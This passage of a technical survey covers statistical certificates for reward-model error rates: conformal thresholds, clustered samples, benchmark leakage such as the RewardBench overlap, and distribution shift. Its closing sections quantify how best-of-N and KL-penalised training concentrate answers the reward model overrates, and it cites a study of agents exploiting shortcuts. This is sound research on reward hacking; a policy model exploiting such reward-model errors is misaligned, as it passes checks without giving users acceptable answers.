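Cherian and Candès tested conformal intervals with 90% overall coverage on 4,000 simulated cases. The input was a number between 0 and 5, and the groups were 1,275 ranges of that number. They found with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

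This confidence level holds only asymptotically. In simulations with a nominal level of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 cases, and in about 87% to 91% with 800 or 1,600. Cherian and Candès consider this gap small and argue that a finite-sample method would have to be conservative. The asymptotic method is reasonable for exploring a reward model's weaknesses, but a 90% certificate shouldn't rely on a method whose actual coverage can be as low as 81%.

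They also distinguish certifying that a group is safe from flagging one that may not be. A false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a false certificate can leave patients unprotected. They therefore limit the expected share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of any false flag. They applied this method to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a rate of false high-risk predictions at least five percentage points above average.

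Splitting the sample gives an exact guarantee for groups that the auditor discovers. The auditor searches one half for groups, for instance by fitting a decision tree to the reward model's errors and treating each branch as a group. The auditor then computes Clopper–Pearson bounds on the other half, corrected only for the groups that the search produced. The search can be informal, as long as it doesn't use the second half.

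Finding no bad group in the first half doesn't prove that none exists. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that detecting unfairly treated subgroups is computationally equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding a good rule in a class even if none of its rules fits the data perfectly. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) notes that researchers believe agnostic learning is intractable for all but the simplest classes. An auditor may therefore have enough labels to expose a bad group but no practical way to find it.

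### Groups that are invisible when the system runs

Some groups can be identified only in the held-out sample. Suppose three nurses judge each held-out answer, and two find an answer unacceptable while the third approves it. The auditor knows this answer is disputed, but the company can't tell which new answers would divide the nurses, so it can't give disputed answers their own threshold.

Xiang and colleagues studied this problem in gallbladder surgery. Surgeons need a clear view of certain structures before cutting, and software can check a video to confirm that they have it. Three experts from a pool of twenty judged each video. In 495 training videos, most of the experts judged the view insufficient, but in 135 of these, one of the three considered it sufficient.

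A standard threshold, set to confirm 10% of insufficient videos on average, confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones in the test set, or 21%. Xiang and colleagues show why better software may not lower this rate. An ideal system would score each video by the share of all twenty experts who would approve it. Disputed videos tend to have higher shares than videos nobody approved, so they are the first insufficient videos to pass the threshold. No other rule with the same average rate of false confirmations confirms more sufficient videos than this system, or more disputed ones. If the overall rate stays at 10%, cutting the rate of false confirmations for undisputed videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate for disputed videos from 21% to 29%.

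Their solution uses one threshold for all videos. The auditor tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, checking whether the rate of false confirmations is below the limit in every group, including the disputed one, and stops at the first threshold where any group fails. Each test can use the full $\delta$ because a threshold is approved only if every group passes. The search is safe because, unlike the selective error in HG-CRC, each group's rate can only increase as the threshold loosens. The system needs the experts' votes during calibration but not when it runs.

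With limits of 10% for both the risk and $\delta$, the new threshold confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos, but the share of sufficient videos confirmed at the right time fell from 35% to 10%. The 95% upper bound for 2 in 39 is 15%, so the test alone doesn't establish that the true rate is below 10%. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover the system exactly as they used it, partly because videos from the same hospital are not independent and the test set had a different mix of votes.

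The health company would face the same trade-off if it protected disputed answers. Raising the threshold for everyone would hold back many good answers, especially if the reward model gives good and disputed answers similar scores. More labels could release some of those good answers by reducing the safety margin that a small sample requires, but releasing the rest would require a score that better separates good answers from disputed ones.

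## Checking that the held-out sample matches the cases it stands for

All the guarantees so far assume that the held-out sample and the new cases come from the same source. For preference data, this means that the prompts must be similar, the same language model must write the answers, annotators from the same pool must follow the same instructions, and the reward model must run with the same settings. The developer must also have finished the reward model without using the sample. These conditions can fail even if the policy stays fixed, as this section assumes. The next section covers policies that change because a developer trains them against the reward model.

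### Several pairs from one prompt

Suppose the auditor draws only 400 prompts from the health log and collects five pairs of answers for each. The sample still has 2,000 pairs, and the reward model still gets 400 of them wrong. But the pairs are not independent, because a reward model that gets one pair about a rare drug wrong will often get the other four pairs for that prompt wrong too.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between errors on two pairs from the same prompt, and $m$ the number of pairs per prompt. The effective sample size is the number of independent pairs that would estimate the error rate equally well:

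$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the 2,000 pairs have an effective sample size of $2{,}000/2.2$, or about 909 independent pairs. (At a 20% error rate, this correlation means that if the reward model errs on one pair from a prompt, it has a 44% chance of erring on another pair from that prompt.) An auditor who ignored the correlation would still report an upper bound of 21.5%, but the bound would hold for only about 87% of samples instead of 95%. Labelling more pairs from the same prompts helps only up to a point, because the effective size cannot exceed $400/0.3$, or about 1,333.

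To fix this, the auditor can treat the prompt as the unit and average the errors within each prompt. This gives 400 independent losses between 0 and 1, to which the auditor applies a bound for fractional losses. Gaffke's method gives a bound of about 22.4%, which is valid however the errors within a prompt are correlated. If some prompts have more pairs than others, this average still gives every prompt equal weight, so the auditor should state in the certificate that it covers the error rate averaged over prompts.

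Benchmarks often have the same structure, with several questions about one passage or one question in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for these cases, which adjust for the correlation found in the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes them. Confidence intervals based on these standard errors still rely on a bell-curve approximation, however, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), by Bowyer and colleagues, shows that they fail when there are few clustered questions.

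Pairs labeled by the same annotator also form a cluster, usually a much larger one. If ten nurses label 200 pairs each, a correlation of only 0.02 within each nurse's pairs reduces the effective sample size from 2,000 to about 400. Whether this matters depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers agreement with these ten nurses, and the auditor assigns each pair to one of them at random, the pairs are independent and the ordinary bound holds. If it covers nurses in general, the independent units are the nurses, and the auditor has only ten of them.

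### Conformal thresholds for clustered data

Conformal methods need a similar change. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) replaces exchangeability with a weaker condition, *hierarchical exchangeability*, which means that reordering the prompts, or the pairs within a prompt, doesn't change the joint distribution. The paper's method, HCP, gives each of the $K$ held-out prompts a weight of $1/(K+1)$ and divides it equally among the prompt's pairs. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinitely large misfit that stands for the new prompt. The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these weighted misfits. Coverage on a pair from a new prompt is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$.

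Lee and colleagues compare HCP with earlier methods by Dunn and colleagues. In one simulation, the target was 80% and the calibration data had 50 groups of five cases:

| Method | Use of each group's cases | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | Share the group's weight equally | $1-\alpha$ | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling CDFs | The same, with no weight for the new group | $1-\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{K+1}$ | 79.5% | 3.69 |
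| Double Conformal | Set a threshold in each group, then one across groups | $1-\alpha$ | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| Subsampling Once | Keep one random case per group | $1-\alpha$ | 80.5% | 3.85 |

Subsampling Once is the easiest to explain in a certificate, but it discards four fifths of the labels here, and its coverage varied nearly twice as much between trials as HCP's. Dunn and colleagues' fourth method averages the results of many such subsamples, but they could prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$ for it. Lee and colleagues raise the guarantee to $1-\alpha$ by showing that the method amounts to HCP on a resampled dataset.

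The guarantee for Pooling CDFs also limits how much average coverage an auditor can lose by ignoring the clusters. If every prompt has the same number of pairs, ordinary split conformal prediction never uses a lower threshold than Pooling CDFs, so with 400 prompts and a 90% target, its average coverage is still at least 89.8%. With ten nurses as the clusters, the same formula guarantees only 81.8%. Clustering by prompt therefore does little harm to a marginal guarantee, but it can do serious harm to a high-probability one, because it makes coverage vary much more from sample to sample.

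These results concern a new case from a new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that Dunn and colleagues also studied a new case from a group already in the sample, such as the next pair to be labeled by a nurse who labeled some of the sample.

### Choosing the winner on a public benchmark

Suppose a developer compares ten reward models on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs and keeps the one with the lowest observed error rate. All ten have a true error rate of 20% and make their errors independently. Each observed rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the lowest of the ten averages 18.1%. The winner seems two points better than the others, although all ten are equally good. The 95% upper bound on its error rate will be below the true rate up to 40% of the time, because the bound fails whenever any of the ten observed rates is low enough by chance.

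The auditor can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of models. For a winner with 181 errors, this raises the bound only slightly, from 20.2% to 21.4%. Alternatively, the auditor can test only the winner on 1,000 fresh pairs, where it would make about 200 errors, for an ordinary bound of 22.2%. The correction is valid even if the models make the same mistakes, but it requires an honest count of the models. *evalci* applies a similar correction for every pairwise comparison, including those the user might not have reported.

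The versions a correction must cover are hard to count when developers adapt to the results. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, sees only whether each one beats the current best, and uses the answer to decide what to try next. Those yes-or-no answers could have led to any of $1+2+\dots+512 = 1{,}023$ versions, so the correction has to cover them all, and the bound rises to 23.2%. A developer who sees exact scores has far more possible paths, and on a public leaderboard nobody knows how many there are.

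Choosing the target error level from the held-out cases also counts as selection. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use conformal thresholds to decide how many answers to sample during training. They originally chose both the error level and the thresholds from the same held-out cases. They now recommend using a separate half for each, because the theorem requires an error level that doesn't depend on the data used to set the thresholds. In their check, splitting the data changed the sampling budget for fewer than 4% of prompts.

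### When test prompts leak into training

Leakage is worse than selection because adjusting for the number of models cannot correct for it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit shortcuts, distinguishes leakage through cases that share a source, through near-duplicates that text matching misses, and through repeated queries to the same test. Leakage can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three copies of six benchmarks and 10,000 clean examples scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on 15,000 clean examples.

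The best-documented case for reward models concerns *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. It came with a warning that some models might have trained on its source material. Later that year, its maintainers told the developers of a leading reward model that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The prompts came from a synthetic dataset, and the maintainers suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated it, had itself trained on the test prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, then searched several preference datasets for shared runs of more than seven words:

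| Training dataset | Benchmark prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The cleaned version leaves out 4,957 pairs, a figure that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also reports. After retraining without them, the smaller reward model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger one's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflicted with the benchmark's. This is possible, because the overlap was in the prompts, and a model can see a test prompt in training without seeing the test's answers or verdict. So there is no evidence that this leak inflated the scores. The leak still violates the assumption behind a certificate, and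 nobody could have known the direction of its effect without retraining.

Even without leakage, high scores on the benchmark had become hard to interpret. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that the correct answers to the benchmark's mathematics prompts were formatted differently from the incorrect ones, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the format. The best models had also passed 95%. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered their data further and reached 96.8%, they could not tell whether the reward model was better or had overfitted. They later found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that improvements from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently carry over to seven newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

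Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations with real users and checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common evaluations of language models. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Most of the new prompts have four candidate answers instead of two, so the drop does not measure contamination. A better clue is that scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained. They read this as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

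The new benchmark is now public, and Malik and colleagues alone have tested over 100 reward models on it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists ways to slow the decay of benchmarks, such as hiding the answers, adding unique marker strings that make copies easy to find, and continually collecting new problems. An auditor can more simply draw a private sample from the company's log after the developer has finished the reward model. If users keep asking questions that are already in the training data, some may appear in the sample, but such repeats will also occur among future cases, so the bound remains valid.

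### When the mix of topics changes

In the health audit, 9% of the pairs were about mental health, and the reward model got 30% of those wrong. If the share of mental health pairs rises to 30% and the other topics shrink in proportion, the model's expected error rate rises from 20% to 22.3%, above the certified 21.5%.

The eight bounds for separate topics remain valid, provided the reward model's error rate within each topic is unchanged. Let $\lambda_g$ be the new share of topic $g$, with risk $R_g$ and upper bound $U_g$. Then:

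$$R_{\text{new}} = \sum_g \lambda_g R_g \le \sum_g \lambda_g U_g \le \max_g U_g$$

All eight bounds hold together with 95% confidence, so the weighted bound holds with the same confidence for every possible mix at once. It is 29.3% for the new mix and at most 39.2% for any mix, which is the bound for mental health. Covering every mix makes the bound looser. For the original mix, it is 26.3%, about five points above the direct bound.

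The same argument works for coverage, and for the selective error if the largest group bound meets the limit. It explains why separate thresholds did much better than a global one when Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions. The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing changes within a topic. If a school recommends the assistant to its pupils, mental health prompts may become more common, and the prompts themselves may also change.

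Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address the case where nobody records which group a new prompt belongs to. The auditor has labelled cases from each of $K$ groups and trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat\lambda_k(x)$ that a new prompt $x$ comes from group $k$. Let $m_k(q)$ be the number of the group's $n_k$ held-out cases with a misfit of at most $q$. The threshold for the new prompt is the smallest $q$ for which

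$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\lambda_k(x)\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Wang and colleagues state three coverage theorems with progressively weaker assumptions about the classifier:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | The probabilities are exactly right for every prompt |
| Multicalibrated | In every possible test population, the prompts that get a given probability really come from the group that often |
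| Multiaccurate | In every possible test population, the probabilities are right on average |

The multiaccurate version averages the probabilities over a batch of new prompts and uses one threshold for the whole batch. In experiments on images and language models, all these methods kept coverage much closer to the target than an unweighted threshold did.

The theory is less secure because, when groups overlap, the right probabilities of group membership depend on the unknown mix of groups. Suppose a question about morning sickness makes up 2% of pregnancy prompts and 1% of symptom prompts. If one prompt in ten is about pregnancy and the rest are about symptoms, the question comes from the pregnancy group 18% of the time. If the topics are equally common, the figure is 67%, so one classifier can't give the right probability in both populations.

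Even exact group probabilities don't guarantee the target coverage when each prompt gets its own threshold. Suppose easy and hard prompts are equally common, and a tenth of the prompts in each group could belong to either. All misfits in the easy group are lower than those in the hard group. On the ambiguous prompts, the misfits are among the lowest in the easy group but lie between the 80th and 90th percentiles in the hard group. With a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold for ambiguous prompts at the hard group's 80th percentile, so it misses every ambiguous case from that group. Coverage is 90% in the easy group, 80% in the hard group and 85% overall, however large the sample. The method is safest when the text makes the group obvious, but then one threshold per group would work about as well.

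### When the serving settings change

A reward model's scores can change even when the prompts and labels stay the same. A company might store the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization), or change the *temperature*, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured how such changes affect conformal sets in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (October 2026). They tested eight language models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed answer options. Their 12 configurations combined three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.

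For the main test, they ran the models at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% target. They calibrated the threshold either in the same configuration or in one of the other 11. Average coverage over the eight models was:

| Benchmark | Same configuration | Average of the other 11 | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
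| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but coverage in the worst configuration was still below the target for six of the eight models.

An example with two answers shows why temperature has such a large effect. When their scores differ by $u$, the lower-scoring answer has probability $1/(1+e^{u/T})$ at temperature $T$. With a 30% cut-off, the set includes this answer for gaps up to 1.69 when $T=2$, but only up to 0.42 when $T=0.5$. An auditor who calibrates at the higher temperature therefore gets sets that are too small at the lower one. Going from the lower temperature to the higher makes them too large.

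An auditor of a reward model can avoid this failure by using the raw score gap as the misfit, because temperature doesn't affect it. Temperature doesn't affect pairwise error either, but quantization can change the scores themselves, so it can affect both. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature changes and quantization are each harmful on their own. But in the experiments meant to separate the two, they fixed one setting only when running the models and still averaged over calibration at every temperature and precision, so those averages can't show how much harm quantization does alone.

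Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested remedies. Pooling calibration data from all 12 configurations gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating each configuration separately and using the most conservative threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets. A reward model usually has a cheaper remedy. The nurses' labels don't depend on the software, so the auditor can rescore the held-out pairs in the new configuration and recompute the bound without paying for new labels. The certificate should name the configuration, and if the company tries several and keeps the best, the correction for selection applies again.

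### A bound for any change

A more general result covers every kind of change at once. The *total variation distance* between the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$ is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Suppose the held-out cases are independent draws from $P$ and the new case is an independent draw from $Q$. Once the auditor has set a threshold, "the new misfit is at most the threshold" is one such event. Its probability under $Q$ is therefore lower than under $P$ by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. Averaging over held-out samples gives:

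$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

For any loss between 0 and 1, the risk rises by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of held-out cases and the distribution of cases in use. If a new children's version supplies 5% of prompts and the rest are unchanged, that distance is at most 0.05, so the certified error rate rises from 21.5% to at most 26.5%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a version that doesn't require independence. Let $Z$ be the list of all $n+1$ cases, with the new one last, and let $Z^i$ be the same list with the new case and case $i$ swapped. Call a case *strange* if its misfit is in the top fraction $\alpha$ of the list, which is when a conformal set would miss its label.

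1. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ cases can be strange, so the probabilities of being strange add up to at most $\alpha(n+1)$.
2. The new case is strange in $Z$ exactly when the case in position $i$ is strange in $Z^i$.
3. The probability that position $i$ holds a strange case differs between $Z$ and $Z^i$ by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$.

Averaging over all positions gives:

$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i)$$

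Under exchangeability, every distance in the sum is zero, so the ordinary guarantee holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the full proof, including for a weighted version.

Giving recent cases more weight helps when the data drift slowly. The auditor fixes the weights in advance, for example at 0.99 for the latest case, $0.99^2$ for the one before and so on. Suppose the cases are independent and each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the distance from the new case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 10 percentage points. With the decaying weights, it allows a fall of up to 2 points, but the threshold varies more because it depends mostly on the last few hundred cases.

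The total variation bound is often far too pessimistic. When the share of mental health prompts rises from 9% to 30%, the total variation distance is 0.21, and the resulting error bound is 42.5%, compared with 29.3% from the topic bounds. Barber and colleagues show that the bound can use the distance between the misfits instead of the distance between the full cases, so changes that don't affect the misfits no longer count.

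Even the total variation distance between old and new misfits can be too strict. If a company starts rounding scores to two decimal places, the old and new misfits may have no values in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even though no misfit has moved noticeably. Coverage at a threshold depends only on the share of misfits below it, so a bound can instead use the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves bounds based on this distance and gives an example where they support 90% coverage in large samples while total variation supports no guarantee.

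### Why the distance can't be certified

To use the bound, the auditor needs an upper limit on the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating this distance is impractical without the two probability densities. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, add that the new cases have no labels. Lin and colleagues reweight the held-out cases by how similar their prompts are to those of the new cases. This is a kind of density-ratio weighting, which the next section covers.

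A better estimator would not solve this problem. Suppose that June's prompts come from a random half of the texts that could have appeared in January, so the distance is 0.5. If no text is common enough to appear twice in samples of 2,000, there is no way to tell from the samples that the other half is missing. Any procedure that certifies a distance below 0.5 when nothing has changed would therefore wrongly certify it just as often here.

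The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new misfits is easier to bound because each misfit is a single number, but bounding it requires labels for the new cases. With 2,000 old and 2,000 new labels, a standard inequality gives a margin of about 6.6 points at 95% confidence. With the 2,000 new labels alone, an auditor can bound the new error rate directly, with a margin of about 1.5 points.

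### What tests of exchangeability can detect

Tests can show that the sample no longer matches. The auditor can train a classifier to distinguish January's prompts from June's and try it on 1,000 prompts it hasn't seen, half from each month. If it identifies the month correctly for 560 of them, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The result also gives a lower limit on the distance, about 0.07 with 95% confidence, because no classifier can be right more than $(1+d_{\mathrm{TV}})/2$ of the time. A classifier that does no better than chance gives no upper limit, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

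If new labels arrive one by one, the auditor can rank each new misfit among the earlier ones. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, so the auditor can bet on high ranks as in the betting bounds. Turning one dollar into 20 is evidence of a change. Barber and colleagues mention that statisticians use such sequential tests to detect when a change occurred.

Neither test measures the quantity the certificate bounds. The classifier might pick out June's prompts because they mention a new brand of vitamins, which may not affect the reward model's errors. It would also miss a change in the nurses' instructions, because it doesn't use labels. Tests on labels are more relevant but have low power in small samples. If the error rate rises from 20% to 25%, a comparison of the original 2,000 labels with 200 new ones will miss the rise about half the time.

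Those 200 labels are more useful for computing a new bound. If the reward model gets 40 of them wrong, its error rate on current cases is at most 25.2% with 95% confidence. That bound is looser than the original 21.5%, but it holds even if the cases have changed since January and the old sample no longer represents them.

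## What remains when a policy is optimised against the reward model

When a developer trains a policy to raise the reward model's score, the answers change even if the prompts, the nurses and the reward model stay the same. A new mix of topics might raise or lower the error rate, but this training favours high-scoring answers, both those that are good and those that the reward model overrates. The held-out answers came from the old policy, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and they under-represent the overrated answers.

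### Choosing the best of N answers

Call an answer *overrated* if the reward model scores it above a fixed cut-off but nurses would find it unacceptable. Suppose the base policy, the language model before any optimization, writes an overrated answer with probability $p$. Best-of-$N$ sampling can return an overrated answer only if at least one of the $N$ independent draws is overrated, so:

$$P(\text{selected answer is overrated}) \le 1-(1-p)^N$$

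The two sides are equal when overrated answers outscore all others. With $p = 1\%$ and $N = 64$, the bound is about 47%. If the reward model's errors were independent of its scores, the actual probability would still be 1%. If $p$ varies between prompts, the bound holds with the average $p$, because the right-hand side is concave in $p$.

An auditor can use this formula to convert a certificate for the base policy, but the conversion requires many labels. To limit overrated answers to 5% after best-of-64, $p$ must be at most 0.08%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,738 labelled base answers with none overrated. Labelling 59 of the selected answers and finding none overrated gives the same guarantee. The total variation bound from the previous section doesn't help, because the distance between the two policies is 0.92 when scores don't tie.

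Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the loss of accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a public reward model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

One remedy is to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so subtracting its error from the reward score penalises them. With this penalty, accuracy at $N = 512$ was 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard further, to 22.1%, so using the score lowered accuracy there. The proof covers only a simplified linear setting, so the method is a useful heuristic but cannot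 support a certificate.

### Density ratios and the KL penalty

The *density ratio* $w(x,y)$ is how much more likely the new policy is than the base policy to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For best-of-$N$ without ties, it is:

$$w(x,y) = N\,F(x,y)^{N-1}$$

Here $F(x,y)$ is the share of the base policy's answers to prompt $x$ that score lower than $y$. The ratio never exceeds $N$, however wrong the scores are.

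The ratio also determines how much an average error can grow. Suppose the reward model's squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$ under the base policy, and let $C$ be the average of $w$ under the new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. For best-of-64, $C$ is about 32, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the base policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a bound of about 0.57.

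No selection rule can fully avoid this. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any algorithm there is a case where its answers are worse than those of some comparison policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ now describes the comparison policy. They also give a selection method that comes close to this limit and, unlike best-of-$N$, doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

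Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit like $N$. The objective in the opening section subtracts a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ (many papers write $\beta$) from the average score. The policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes it has the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)\big]$$

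The objective for one prompt equals $\tau \ln Z(x) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The ratio grows exponentially with the score. Suppose all overrated answers have one score, all other answers have a lower one, and the difference is the overrated answers' *lead*. Their share of the output is then:

| | Overrated answers are 1 in 100 under the base policy | 1 in a million |
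|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 47% | 0.006% |
| KL penalty, lead of $5\tau$ | 60% | 0.015% |
| KL penalty, lead of $10\tau$ | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| KL penalty, lead of $20\tau$ | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With $\tau = 0.1$, a lead of $20\tau$ is two points. An audit of 2,000 base answers would almost certainly contain none of the one-in-a-million answers, but they would make up nearly all of the optimal policy's output. If the developer limits scores to an interval of length $R$, the ratio is at most $e^{R/\tau}$, which is about 485 million for $R = 20\tau$. To match best-of-64's limit of 64, scores could span only about $4.2\tau$.

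Developers often report the KL divergence as a sign of how far a policy has moved. For best-of-$N$ without ties, it is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 3.17 when $N = 64$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an estimator whose expected value is an upper bound on this divergence. But another policy with a KL divergence of 3.17 could raise the probability of an overrated answer from 1% to about 80%, compared with 47% for best-of-64. With a divergence of 4.6 or more, a policy could produce overrated answers every time.

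### Reweighting the old labels

If the auditor knows the density ratios, the old labels can still support a guarantee for the new policy. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each held-out misfit a weight proportional to its ratio. They give the new case its own weight, placed on an infinitely large misfit:

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + w_{\text{new}}}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + w_{\text{new}}}$$

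The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of this weighted list.

The proof changes one step of the usual argument about ranks. Suppose we know the $n+1$ cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, but here case $i$ is the new one with probability proportional to $w_i$. The new misfit therefore falls at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

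The theorem requires the distribution of labels to stay the same for any given prompt and answer. This is more plausible for preference data than for most data, because nurses read the text without knowing which policy wrote it. The developer can mostly meet this condition by keeping the same nurses and instructions. The base policy must also be able to produce every answer the new one can. This second condition fails if the developer sampled the held-out answers with a setting that discards unlikely words.

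The cost is a smaller effective sample size, for which Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For best-of-64, the auditor can estimate each weight by generating many unlabelled answers to the same prompt. With 2,000 held-out answers, the effective sample size is about 62. The new answer's weight can be as high as 64, and if it exceeds 10% of the total weight, a 90% interval covers the whole scale. Avoiding this takes about 576 held-out answers, 64 times the nine that an ordinary 90% interval needs.

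For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the developer can calculate the ratio exactly by dividing the probabilities that the two models assign to the answer. But a long answer's ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens (word fragments). If an answer has 300 tokens and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 2,000 answers give an effective sample size of about 100. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a few answers carry nearly all the weight and the sample is practically useless. The problem is worse for pairs of answers, because the two ratios multiply.

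When the ratios are unknown, the auditor can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case probability $\hat p$ of being new, the estimated ratio is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with an artificial shift and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. But each case had only five input variables, and estimating a ratio between two distributions of long texts is much harder. The finite-sample guarantee also doesn't hold with estimated ratios. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), which studies risk control when the shift has to be estimated, concludes that unlabelled diagnostics miss some problems that only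 a labelled audit can detect.

### When the labels helped to create the policy

Weighted conformal prediction also requires the held-out labels to be independent of the new policy. Suppose the health company uses its nurses' labels to improve the reward model, trains a policy against that model, and then uses the same labels to calibrate intervals for the policy's answers. The labels have influenced which answers the policy gives, so no single fixed ratio describes the shift.

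Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*. Their example is protein design, where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose better ones. They hypothetically swap the new case with each old one in turn. For each swap, they work out which model the engineer would have trained and which proteins it would have proposed, and use the resulting ratio as the weight. The coverage guarantee is the usual marginal one and holds at any sample size.

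The direct version retrains the model for every case and every possible label. This is manageable for simple regression models but infeasible for a reward model with billions of parameters followed by a reinforcement learning run. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that splitting the data avoids the problem. If some labels train the model and others only calibrate the intervals, the calibration labels are independent of the new policy and ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies. An auditor should therefore keep the calibration labels out of every decision about the policy, including when to stop training.

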